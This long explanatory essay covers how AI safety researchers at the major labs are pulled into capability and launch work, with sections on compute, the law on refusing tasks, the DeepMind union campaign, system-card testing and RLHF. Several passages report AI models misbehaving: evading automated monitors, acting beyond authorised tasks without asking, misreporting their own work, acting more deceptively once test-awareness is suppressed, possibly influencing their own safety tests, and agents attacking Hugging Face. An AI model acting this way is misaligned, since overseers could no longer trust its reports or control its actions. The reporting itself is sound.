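Accounts as detailed as Shah's are hard to find for the other two companies. At Anthropic, a team's mandate seems to largely determine which projects its researchers work on. When Evan Hubinger introduced the company's alignment stress-testing team in January 2024, he described its job as attacking Anthropic's own alignment techniques and evaluations and showing by experiment how they could fail. A researcher who joins such a team knows roughly what the work will be, and finding faults is fairly different work from improving the product. Joe Carlsmith similarly joined to work on one specific document. But Anthropic prefers a few large research efforts, which leaves researchers less room to pursue their own projects.

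Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who helped build Codex at OpenAI and left in 2025, described research there as very bottom-up. He said researchers acted like small executives, pursuing their own ideas, and that problems got attention when someone found them interesting. He wasn't on a safety team, so his account is weak evidence about safety staff. It also seems to conflict with OpenAI's 2026 adverts, which mention deployment sprints and priorities that follow the organisation's needs. Both could be true if researchers choose their own projects for most of the year and lose that freedom when a launch approaches.

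### Computing power as part of the arrangement

Freedom to choose a project helps much less without the computing power to carry it out. Retraining a large model takes many specialised chips, and chips that are running a safety experiment can't serve customers or train the next model. A researcher who can't get enough of them has to shrink the experiment or join a project that already has an allocation, and that project may well be tied to a training run or a release. A company can therefore push safety staff towards capability work without asking them to do it.

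OpenAI made the most specific promise on this. In July 2023 it set up the Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out, within four years, how to align AI systems much smarter than people. It pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over those four years. This was a fixed amount, though people often remember it as a fifth of the company's computing power. If OpenAI's supply had tripled, the same amount would have been less than 7% of the total.

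In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that Superalignment had never received anything close to the promised 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Some of these people hadn't known how the 20% would be spread over the four years. It could have meant 5% a year, or very little at first and most of it at the end. Fortune's sources were anonymous, but Leike had said much the same publicly when he resigned that month, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". By the time Fortune published its report, OpenAI had dissolved the team, less than a year into the four-year period.

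Shah wrote in February 2025 that a lack of computing power wasn't holding back any of ASAT's projects, and that he didn't expect this to change in the foreseeable future. He was recruiting at the time, and teams that pick their own projects tend to pick ones they have the computing power to run. Still, he would have heard any complaints about a shortage, and in July 2026 he and Farquhar told applicants that Shah's earlier answers to common worries mostly still held.

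ASAT seems to have been much better supplied with computing power than Superalignment. But it had no published quota, so outsiders would find it hard to tell if its supply shrank. With OpenAI's published number, people could at least see that the company had fallen short. A useful pledge would also have to define safety computing, because a company could otherwise meet it with RLHF runs it wanted to do anyway.

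### Written rules and custom

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI do not appear to have published anything that gives staff a right to decline capability work. Their written policies instead cover raising concerns. Google ends its code of conduct by telling employees to remember "don't be evil" and to speak up if they see something they think isn't right. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in 2024. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, Anthropic promised staff that they could report breaches anonymously and without retaliation.

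Google took the same line in October 2026, after several DeepMind researchers resigned over military contracts. According to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*, a spokesperson said that employees had "dedicated channels" for raising concerns and that strict policies prevented any retaliation. An employee can use such a channel to object to a project, but the statement did not cover what happens if the company hears the objection and still tells them to do the work.

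Custom fills some of that gap. ASAT's members can raise objections and expect a hearing, and managers have little reason to force a project on anyone in a team where people choose their own. But these customs work mainly by preventing confrontations, so there is almost no record of what happens when one occurs. The public evidence includes no well-documented case of a safety researcher at these companies formally refusing a capability task and either keeping or losing their job. If a candidate is told that "nobody here has ever had to do that," the answer is an encouraging sign about the team's habits but weak evidence of what a manager would do under pressure.

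### The union campaign at DeepMind

DeepMind staff in London have tried to get a written right to refuse projects. Their campaign began over military contracts rather than scaling. In late April 2026, Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose" (Nolan 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). More than 600 Google employees signed an open letter against the deal. Staff also objected to the Israeli military's use of Google's technology. Google had already removed from its website, in February 2025, a commitment not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

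At the start of May, DeepMind workers asked management to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, as their representatives. They had four main demands:

- an end to the use of Google's AI by the US and Israeli militaries
- the return of the commitment on weapons and surveillance
- an independent body to oversee ethics
- an individual right to refuse to contribute to projects on moral grounds.

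The campaign's best-known figure is that 98% of the CWU members at DeepMind who voted were in favour. Nolan noted that there had been no vote among employees generally, and CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) gives the percentage but not the number of voters. The unions wanted to represent at least 1,000 staff connected to the London office. The union members who voted were, unsurprisingly, nearly unanimous, but the result is weak evidence of how many of their colleagues agreed.

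Google first replied that the process was at an early stage and that it valued constructive dialogue. On 19 May it rejected voluntary recognition but offered talks through Acas, the state-funded conciliation service. Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) reports that this opened 20 working days for talks, which the two sides could agree to extend. If the talks failed, the unions could apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent body that can force an employer to recognise a union. The CWU expected a formal ballot of staff in the coming months.

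On 1 December 2026, seven months after the campaign became public, the ballot had still not taken place, and staff had neither union recognition nor a right to refuse projects. In *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, Steinhorn (2026) wrote that a vote was coming soon and would cover about 1,200 people in London. Organisers hoped for a turnout above half and a majority in favour. Steinhorn's publication is sympathetic to unions and the current employees she interviewed were anonymous, but those employees had little reason to understate their progress.

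#### What recognition would cover

A yes vote might not give staff a right to refuse projects either. When Google turned the unions down, a spokesperson described their request as one to bargain "on pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). Employees told Steinhorn that management now argues they can negotiate only over those matters, not over which contracts and technologies they work on.

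That argument is largely correct about what the law can compel. Under the British statutory procedure, a recognised union gains the right to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, and anything beyond that needs the employer's agreement. Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* also asks workers to support bargaining over "Pay, Hours & Holidays". The petition is undated and may belong to an earlier attempt, since the same unions had already brought a case against Google UK. The Central Arbitration Committee published its *CAC Outcome* on that case in 2025.

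The unions can still ask for a right to refuse, and Google could grant one, but recognition alone wouldn't oblige Google to discuss it. The unions would be relying on their bargaining power, which Steinhorn's interviewees thought was unusually strong because DeepMind's researchers are hard to replace and the company worries about losing them.

#### Whether it would help someone who objects to scaling

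Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had helped to organise staff, resigned in October 2026. HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* reports her view that the danger lies in human decisions to build AI into military systems without limits. She thought attention to rogue models let the company's leaders avoid responsibility. One current employee told Steinhorn that people in the United States care more about AI's existential risk than about contracts with war departments, which implies that the London organisers mostly don't. So the campaign is poor evidence that DeepMind's staff want protection from capability work.

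Some people hold both concerns. Alex Turner worked on AI safety at DeepMind for more than two years and resigned in June. He wrote that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign the Pentagon deal, and that he could not stay "in good conscience" after it did, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*.

If Google adopted a right to refuse projects "on moral grounds", it would cover a person who thinks scaling is wrong. Steinhorn says the organisers want the right especially for technology that lets militaries automate killing or helps governments carry out surveillance. If negotiators limited it to such cases, a researcher who will work only on safety would gain nothing from it.

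Even military objectors might get less from the right to decline projects than they expect. Liguori's project used machine learning to route electricity through power grids. In April, the day after Google announced the Pentagon contract, she used sick leave and holiday to stop working. She objected to what the company did with its technology, but she had no military task to decline. Someone who improves Gemini's reasoning is in a similar position, because the Pentagon can use the same family of models as everyone else. That person would have to refuse all work on improving Gemini to keep out of military work.

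The campaign's term for doing this collectively was a "research strike", which Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* defines as abstaining from work expected to significantly improve core products such as Gemini. This is close to the performance test, with an added condition about which product benefits. During the strike, participants would have roughly the same duties as a safety-only researcher. Someone studying a model's internals could join with little change to their work, while a member of ASAT's Deep Alignment subteam, which puts its work into Gemini, might have to stop theirs. The strikers would also have to decide whether a reward model that makes Gemini more honest counts as a significant improvement.

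Nolan reported in May, citing CWU, that the campaign included research strikes, but Computer Weekly wrote only that staff around the world were considering them, and none appears to have taken place. After resigning, Liguori said staff should have gone on strike that year, and she told Steinhorn she wasn't claiming a strike was close.

### What the law gives someone who refuses

Neither American nor British law gives employees a general right to refuse lawful work because they believe it is dangerous or wrong. Training a larger model is lawful in both countries. A researcher who declines to help must therefore rely on narrower rules, most of which are better suited to other kinds of objectors.

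#### United States

Most American employees work "at will", which means that their employer can dismiss them for any reason the law doesn't forbid. The employer can usually change their duties too, and a job description rarely counts as a promise to keep those duties the same. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, forbids employers from punishing people who refuse to take part in breaking a law or regulation. That would help a researcher who refused to falsify a safety report required by law, but not one who refused to work on the next training run simply because they thought it was too big.

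Federal discrimination law requires employers to accommodate religious beliefs, including moral convictions that a person holds as strongly as others hold a traditional faith. In *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), the Supreme Court made these claims easier to win by requiring employers who refuse an accommodation to show that it would substantially burden their business. A lifelong pacifist who refuses to work on weapons could have a reasonable claim. Someone who refuses to scale models because they see a 10% chance of catastrophe would probably have a weaker one, because a forecast looks more like an opinion about policy than a conviction about how to live. The law also doesn't protect purely political or economic views.

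Federal labour law gives some protection to employees who act together, including when they stop work over pay or working conditions. It generally doesn't cover a partial strike, in which people stay at work and expect full pay but refuse some of their tasks. A research strike as Computer Weekly defines it could count as a partial strike, so a DeepMind researcher in California would be taking a real risk by joining one.

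#### United Kingdom

British employees have to follow instructions that are lawful, reasonable and within their contract. Someone whose contract limits them to safety research can argue that an order to work on pretraining falls outside it, though a broad title such as "research engineer", or a clause about other reasonable duties, would make that harder. An employer can treat an unjustified refusal as misconduct. It must have a fair reason and follow a fair process before dismissing someone, but in ordinary cases that protection starts only after two years in the job. This qualifying period is due to fall to six months in January 2027.

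The Equality Act 2010 protects philosophical beliefs as well as religious ones, if they are serious, coherent and about a weighty part of human life. In *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009) a tribunal accepted that a belief in man-made climate change, and in a moral duty to act on it, could qualify. A belief that people must not build superintelligence might qualify by the same reasoning. But a protected belief doesn't entitle a person to refuse work that conflicts with it. In *Ladele v Islington* (2009) a registrar refused for religious reasons to conduct civil partnerships for same-sex couples. The Court of Appeal found that the council could require her to conduct them, because the requirement was a proportionate way of pursuing a legitimate aim. A laboratory would make a similar argument for requiring its engineers to work on its models.

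Parliament has given some workers a right to refuse particular work, but it has not done so for people who work on AI. The Abortion Act 1967 lets medical staff with a conscientious objection decline to take part in abortions, except when the treatment is necessary to save the patient's life or prevent grave permanent injury.

British law is more favourable to a research strike than American law. A union can ballot its members on action short of a strike, and if the ballot is lawful, the employer can't fairly dismiss people for taking part, though it can withhold pay. The dispute must be mainly about matters such as terms of employment. A demand that each employee have the right to refuse certain projects meets that condition more clearly than a demand to cancel a contract with the Pentagon, which might fail it. The right to refuse may therefore be the union's safest legal ground for a strike,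 even though Google doesn't have to bargain over it.

#### Reporting a risk and refusing a task

Both countries protect people who report dangers much better than people who refuse work. In Britain, workers are protected from their first day in the job against dismissal for making a "protected disclosure". IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* sets out the conditions. The worker must disclose information and reasonably believe both that disclosing it is in the public interest and that it tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger, such as a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health and safety. Test results showing that a model helps people make a weapon could meet these conditions, but a general complaint that the company is moving too fast probably wouldn't.

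The law also overrides any contract term that would prevent such a disclosure. This mattered at DeepMind in October 2026, when staff found clauses in their contracts that banned them for life from criticising the company. Google told staff it would not enforce the ban against people who leave, and removed the post-employment part for new hires. By December, according to Steinhorn, it was looking to amend existing contracts too.

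Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has protected employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer can't punish them for telling the authorities, or certain people inside the company, that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The act would cover many safety researchers when they report such a danger, but it doesn't give them a right to stop working on the model they reported.

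A British case shows how narrow this kind of protection is. In *Bolton School v Evans* (2006), a teacher believed that his school's new computer system was insecure and broke into it to prove the point. The school disciplined him. The Court of Appeal accepted that the law protected what he told the school about the weakness, but not the break-in. If a researcher reported that a training run was dangerous and then refused to work on it, an employer could similarly argue that it was punishing the refusal, not the report. A tribunal would have to decide whether that was true.

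A protected report also does not oblige the company to change anything. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist at DeepMind, made a formal disclosure about the lifetime ban in September 2026. He said nothing changed, and he resigned the next month over Google's military work. The ban began to loosen only after he and Liguori made it public.

A researcher who intends to refuse a task because of a safety risk should first report the risk in writing, with evidence, and then refuse separately. The law may protect the report even if it doesn't protect the refusal, and a dated record makes it harder for the company to claim later that it dismissed the researcher for an unrelated reason.

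## What safety teams do for product launches

When people in safety-only roles are asked to do product work, it is most likely to be for a launch. Such a request is hard to refuse because the company needs somebody to test the model, most of the people who know how are on the safety teams, and hardly anyone thinks skipping the tests would be safer. The request also comes with a deadline, which most safety research doesn't have.

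### How Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6

A pre-release assessment is the testing and reporting a company does before launching a model. Companies usually publish the results in a report called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, runs to more than 200 pages and explains the process in unusual detail.

Evaluators began testing before training had ended. They tested several snapshots of the model saved during training, as well as the final release candidate. Some snapshots had been through broad safety training, while others were "helpful-only" versions without the safeguards and harmlessness training. Evaluators used the helpful-only versions because a model that refuses to discuss pathogens reveals little about what it knows. Different snapshots did best in different areas, so Anthropic took the highest score that any of them achieved.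 Early snapshots let evaluators spread out their work, but any test that needs the release candidate has to fit into the time left before launch.

Three teams ran the dangerous-capability evaluations: Bio, Cyber and a new one called Takeoff Intel. The card lists nine kinds of biology evaluation, six cyber evaluations and two suites of AI research tasks, among others. Automated tests are easier to finish before a deadline because staff can rerun them quickly, while an uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people with a task, needs participants and time. In one such trial with experts, Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than the model before it.

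The hardest judgement was whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The model's benchmark scores had roughly reached the thresholds below which Anthropic could rule this out, so the company relied mostly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could do the job with the tools available then or soon, though some thought it could with powerful enough tools. In one automated test, the model performed more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) as with Anthropic's standard one. An evaluator without time to try a better scaffold could therefore badly underestimate a model.

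Alignment tests examine what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic staff ran automated audits covering thousands of transcripts, reviewed training data, tested for sabotage and examined the model's internals. The UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and Andon Labs ran external tests. Opus 4.6 sometimes took risky actions without asking the user first, and it had become better at completing suspicious side tasks without triggering automated monitors. Anthropic judged neither problem serious enough to affect the release. People who join its alignment team mainly to do research should still expect to take part in such assessments.

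Safeguards testing covers harmful requests that a model should refuse and harmless ones that it should answer. It also covers long conversations, child safety, self-harm and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document to hijack an AI agent. The pressure of a launch deadline probably ends up falling on safeguards staff. Shah told Wiblin that when Google DeepMind finds problems after deployment, it mostly handles them with filters outside the model. If the same is true of problems found in the final days before a launch, a flaw that an alignment researcher finds in that period becomes a job for whoever maintains the filters.

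The capability teams summarise their findings in a report, which Anthropic's Alignment Stress Testing team then criticises. Hubinger (2024), in *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, called his team a "second line of defense". The people who run the evaluations and build the safeguards are the first line, and his team looks for flaws in their work. Reviewers can't finish until the evaluators have, so earlier delays shorten the review unless the launch date moves.

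### Who decides whether to launch

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive receive the report and the criticism, then decide which level of protection the model needs. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who then decide.

Shah described his team's role at Google DeepMind as advisory. If he thinks something is wrong with a model, he tells his manager, Anca Dragan, who started as head of safety and now co-leads post-training for Gemini. If she agrees, she takes the concern a level higher and recommends against launching. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can overrule them both. Shah disliked the suggestion that his team needed a veto, because it implies that safety staff are adversaries of the company. He sees his job as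 giving decision makers the right information.

Under this arrangement, an objector who only supplies evidence isn't responsible for the launch in the way an executive is, but their work may be used to justify a release they would have opposed. Dragan's position involves a similar trade-off. She has real influence over how Google trains Gemini, so an objection that persuades her should make a difference, but she presumably also has to help get Gemini out on time.

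Outsiders can see much less of OpenAI's process. thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, noted that OpenAI's system cards are far shorter than Anthropic's and called the one for GPT-5.5 "stingy" by comparison. A short card makes it harder to tell what the testers left out, though the company may still have tested the model thoroughly. An employee who wants to know how rushed the last launch was will have to ask the people who worked on it.

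### Reports of rushed testing

#### GPT-4o and the 2025 report on OpenAI

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. That July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its new tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the launch date. According to the paper's anonymous sources, the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. A member of the Preparedness team, which handled the tests, told the paper that this was not the best way to do them. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners on safety but recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

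The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that OpenAI gave its safety staff nine days to assess GPT-4o, and that they worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check their work. The newspaper's sources said a later analysis found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. OpenAI's system card, published in August, almost three months after the launch, rated the model's persuasion risk as medium, a level at which OpenAI's rules allowed release.

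According to the same card, more than 100 outside testers worked on GPT-4o between early March and late June, partly because OpenAI had held back the voice features. The week or nine days therefore covered only part of the testing, but it was the part that OpenAI had designed to catch catastrophic risks. Jan Leike resigned in the week of the launch.

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the testing, reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, after previously allowing months. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023, and one person who worked on those tests said testers found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. Some testers had less than a week to test o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI was about to launch.

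OpenAI answered that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI often tested earlier snapshots rather than the version it released. OpenAI replied that the two were basically identical.

Automation plausibly explains some of the change. A test that took a person a week in 2023 might take a computer an hour now, so a shorter schedule doesn't have to mean a weaker assessment. But automation doesn't help much with problems nobody has thought of yet, and the discovery two months into testing GPT-4 suggests that some of these take a long time to find.

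Like OpenAI, Google and xAI have published safety reports after a launch. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a model card (its name for this kind of report) about three weeks later, explaining that it had considered the early version experimental. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card the next month. Publishing late takes some pressure off the staff who write the report, but outsiders can't use it to question the launch beforehand.

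#### Accounts from 2026

Anthropic reported in 2026 that its staff had relied heavily on Opus 4.6 to debug the software used to test it, analyse results and fix problems "under time pressure". A misaligned model could use that access to influence the tests meant to detect its misalignment. Anthropic warned that as schedules stay tight, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

Anthropic thought the risk with Opus 4.6 was small because its current training methods were unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent goals and it had found no evidence of such goals. The second reason is partly circular, since the model had probably helped to fix some of the tests behind that finding. Anthropic deserves credit for voluntarily disclosing the problem, and it said it was working on ways to reduce it.

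Outside critics were less satisfied. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of the card, thezvi concluded that there had not been enough time for testing, but expected that proper testing would have supported the release anyway. The review quotes Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, who objected to how much of the evaluation Anthropic had left to Claude models. In a second post, thezvi again called the release correct but said that Anthropic's process was "breaking down" and wasn't on track to give reliable answers for Opus 5.

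Anthropic's next cards contain similar signs. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is dated 7 April, and the company corrected it the next day. Anthropic removed a quotation attributed to the wrong model and updated the findings of an outside assessor, Eleos AI Research, to match the latest version of Eleos's report. These are small errors in a long document, though the second suggests that Anthropic had worked from an earlier version of the report.

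Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview. It published the model's 232-page system card on 16 April, the day the model became generally available, according to allthings.how's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*. Anthropic had Mythos Preview review a near-final draft of the card's alignment section, and included the review in the card. According to the review, staff had put the assessment together "under real time pressure". An AI model is an unusual source for a claim about working conditions, but Anthropic's staff chose to publish the review.

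### The case for launch work

A safety team that never worked on launches would be easier to protect from commercial pressure, but it might achieve very little. Outside researchers can do a lot of alignment research, but they can't change how a company trains its next model. On this view, helping with launches is the main reason to have a safety team inside a laboratory, and researchers who want to avoid launch work should work somewhere else.

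Shah says that Google DeepMind has plenty of ideas for improving safety and mostly knows what it needs to do. In his view, the harder problem is getting a safety measure into Gemini without disrupting something else, and the company can manage only a few such changes at a time.

Shah gave examples of what makes a safety method easier or harder to use in a product. Adding a safety dataset to post-training is fairly easy, but sometimes it makes the model worse at something unrelated, and then the team can't use the dataset. A check that runs after the model has written its answer may keep users waiting too long. A method that needs one team to read the model's internals and another to change the software around it is harder to introduce than a monitor that only watches the output and alerts somebody. Shah advises researchers who want a company to use their work to try the simplest method first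 and measure its drawbacks as well as its benefits.

This has changed the kind of people his team needs. Over the year or two before he spoke to Wiblin, the team came to need more people who want to "do the obvious thing and land it" and fewer who would rather find the ideal method and write a paper about it. Software engineering now matters more relative to machine-learning research. In July 2026, Farquhar and Shah wrote that a growing share of the team's effort would go into putting research into practice, continuing this shift.

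The team said it would keep investing in long-term research on aligning very powerful systems, because alignment was the only approach it knew of that might still work as AI becomes far more capable. It also admitted that its focus on future systems had probably made it late to some useful work on present ones. Keeping researchers away from current products can therefore hold back safety work too.

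Launch work can also improve research. Hubinger's team reviews Anthropic's safety reports and builds model organisms, which are deliberately flawed models. He said that if Anthropic learns to make a convincing argument that a powerful model is safe, it can use these models to test the argument. If it can't, it can use them to show other people what the danger looks like and why a pause might be worth it. Spending part of the year looking for holes in real safety reports should give researchers a better idea of which flaws to build.

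*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that Anthropic's deployed models might sabotage the company's work or otherwise act against people's interests, and judged it very low but not negligible. Another benefit was that writing the report and responding to reviewers led Anthropic to revise its account of how things might go wrong. Anthropic also changed how it trains models, to make their written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

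These arguments show that launch work can be real safety work, but not that every researcher should do it. Someone who agrees to test a model and report the results hasn't necessarily agreed to help change how the company trains it.

### Taking tests off the launch schedule

Although Shah argues for more implementation, he thinks the safety community puts too much emphasis on testing models just before release. Companies want to launch a model as soon as they have it, so the people who design these tests have a strong reason to make them quick. They could probably make better tests with more time. Safety staff can push back, he said, but only to a limited extent.

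His alternative is to test regularly for dangerous capabilities and to set the alarm threshold well below the level at which a model would become dangerous. AI capabilities improve fairly steadily, so if last month's model scored below the threshold, the next one is unlikely to have reached the dangerous level. Google DeepMind has worked this way since it first published its Frontier Safety Framework. Shah added that testing before public release comes too late for some risks, because a misaligned model could do more harm inside the company, where it has more permissions.

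Testing on a fixed schedule is probably the most useful idea in this debate for a manager trying to protect research time. Researchers can plan around a test in the first week of every other month, but one that starts whenever the release candidate is ready may interrupt any of their work. Shah's team employs engineers to run the dangerous-capability evaluations and write the frontier safety report, which should leave its researchers with less of that work.

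The approach works only while models are well below the danger level. Anthropic could no longer use benchmarks alone to rule out that Opus 4.6 had reached the next threshold. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reported that in November 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "critical" for cybersecurity risk and "high" for biology and chemistry, and that it was the company's first public model to rate "high" for the ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI responded with more monitoring and stricter filters. Once a model passes the warning level, the company has to show that its safeguards work, which requires testing them on the model it is about to release.

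Shah also makes an exception for a model's tendency to misbehave. Small changes in post-training can alter this tendency a lot, so a good result for the last model isn't much reassurance about the new one. Google DeepMind tests for it before every launch, mostly for present-day harms like helping to write a suicide note, and he said it won't launch a model whose results are bad enough.

### Launches that safety work delayed or limited

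OpenAI provided the best example of that exception mattering. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor and had sometimes misreported what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model also tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said there was always a trade-off where safety and alignment were concerned.

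The new model had improved in other ways, such as fixing an earlier problem with "laziness", and OpenAI planned to keep the base model and train it further, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. So the safety staff's results stopped a release that the company had reasons to want, on the same day that Anthropic launched a competing model and just before OpenAI's developer conference.

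The delay was fairly short. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, which was between two and a half and seven weeks after GPT-6.1 had been due. OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models for a time, and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. Bloomberg reported that the new model was more efficient and better at professional work, but gave no results for the two problems that had stopped GPT-6.1.

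This is good evidence that alignment tests can stop a launch at OpenAI, and weaker evidence that they normally would. The company was under exceptional scrutiny. Its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test that summer, a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to block new OpenAI models that lacked outside safety checks. The flaws would also have annoyed customers, who don't want a coding agent to do things they didn't ask for and then misdescribe what it did. Stopping the launch of a dangerous model that customers loved would be a harder test of the safety team's influence.

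In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to partners, for defensive cybersecurity, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy hadn't required this restriction. Before letting its own staff use an early version in February, Anthropic also spent 24 hours reviewing the model's alignment, which it had never done before an internal release. This review fits Shah's point about risks inside the company, but it also adds a very short deadline for safety staff.

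In August 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, the reverse of the move from safety to product work that safety-only researchers worry about. Anthropic was therefore willing to give up a good deal of product development. But customers pay for reliability and privacy, and none of the three areas is alignment research, so the company's alignment researchers didn't necessarily get more time for their own projects. They may have benefited indirectly if the engineers took over security work that the researchers would otherwise have had to do.

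That same month, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in its risk report. It explained in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that it had become less certain after incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. It still released both models. A worse safety finding can lead to more safeguards, more research or more cautious wording in a report, and only some of these delay a launch.

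### Signs that launches are displacing research

The first check on a launch schedule is how long testers have with the release candidate and whether that time is shrinking. Total testing time is a poor guide because automation shortens it without harm. What the team dropped to meet the last launch date is more revealing. If outside testers had less access, or nobody had time to try a better scaffold or check a surprising result, the schedule was probably too short. Staff who regularly work overnight before launches are also unlikely to do much research the week after.

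Another sign is a finding that stays open from one release to the next. One open question means little, because every honest assessment leaves some. In its system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic repeated a warning from the Opus 4.5 card that confidently ruling out its next capability thresholds was "becoming increasingly difficult". It said it might build more tests of long tasks and was putting more work into understanding biological and chemical threats. A researcher there could ask who has time set aside for this work, and whether a new launch would take that time away.

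When Anthropic's researchers suppressed Opus 4.7's internal signs of recognising a test, the model behaved more deceptively, and the effect was larger than in other recent models. The model may therefore behave well in tests partly because it recognises them. Explaining the effect properly would take a research project. If the company learns about such a problem just before a launch, discloses it and then moves everyone to the next model, its assessments will keep raising research questions that nobody has time to answer.

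The report by Bowman and colleagues shows how hard it is to be thorough when models are released so quickly. They chose completeness over speed, and both Anthropic's stress-testing team and METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI, reviewed several drafts. When the report came out in October 2025, it dealt mainly with Claude Opus 4, which was Anthropic's most capable model when they began writing, and covered later models in much less detail. They thought that more time could have settled some of their disagreements with the reviewers, but they published because the subject was urgent. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic prepared a sabotage risk report by the launch but planned to publish it shortly afterwards.

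Postponed research is the hardest sign for outsiders to see, because companies rarely publish their research plans. Shah's public list of goals for 2025 is an exception, and a manager elsewhere could keep a similar list privately. Postponing a project once for a launch is ordinary, but if the same project is postponed for three launches in a row, the team no longer has time for it. Anthropic published system cards for Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 between February and mid-April 2026, so a researcher waiting for a quiet period after a launch could have waited through all three.

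## How preference learning came to serve capabilities

Safety staff can anticipate a launch because it has a date, but it is harder to foresee that research will end up in a product years later. The best-documented example is RLHF, the main form of preference learning. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind who worried about misaligned AI made it practical in 2017, and five years later OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT. Paul Christiano, who started the project, has defended it at length against people who think it did more harm than good. His defence is an unusually clear account of what the researchers expected and what they got wrong.

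### How RLHF works

Suppose a language model writes two answers to the same question, and a person who reads both says that answer A is better than answer B. The person doesn't have to write a good answer or give marks out of ten. Staff collect thousands of these choices and use them to train a second network, the reward model, which gives every answer a score, $r$. The scores should predict what people choose, according to this formula:

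$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that 73% of people will choose A. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same answer, because only the gap matters. Chess similarly uses the gap between two players' ratings to predict how often the stronger one wins.

The reward model's scores are poor at first, and training improves them by correcting its errors. The penalty for each comparison is $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total penalty, so an unexpected vote for B moves the two scores almost three times as far as an expected vote for A.

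In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to read these answers, so a limited number of human choices can guide a very long training run. The weakness is that the language model may find answers that score well without being good. Engineers therefore usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with:

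$$\text{total} = r - \beta \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{new}}$ and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ are the probabilities that the new and the original model would give that answer, and $\beta$ sets how strict the penalty is. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the penalty lowers the score of an answer that has become 20 times more likely from 2 to 1.7.

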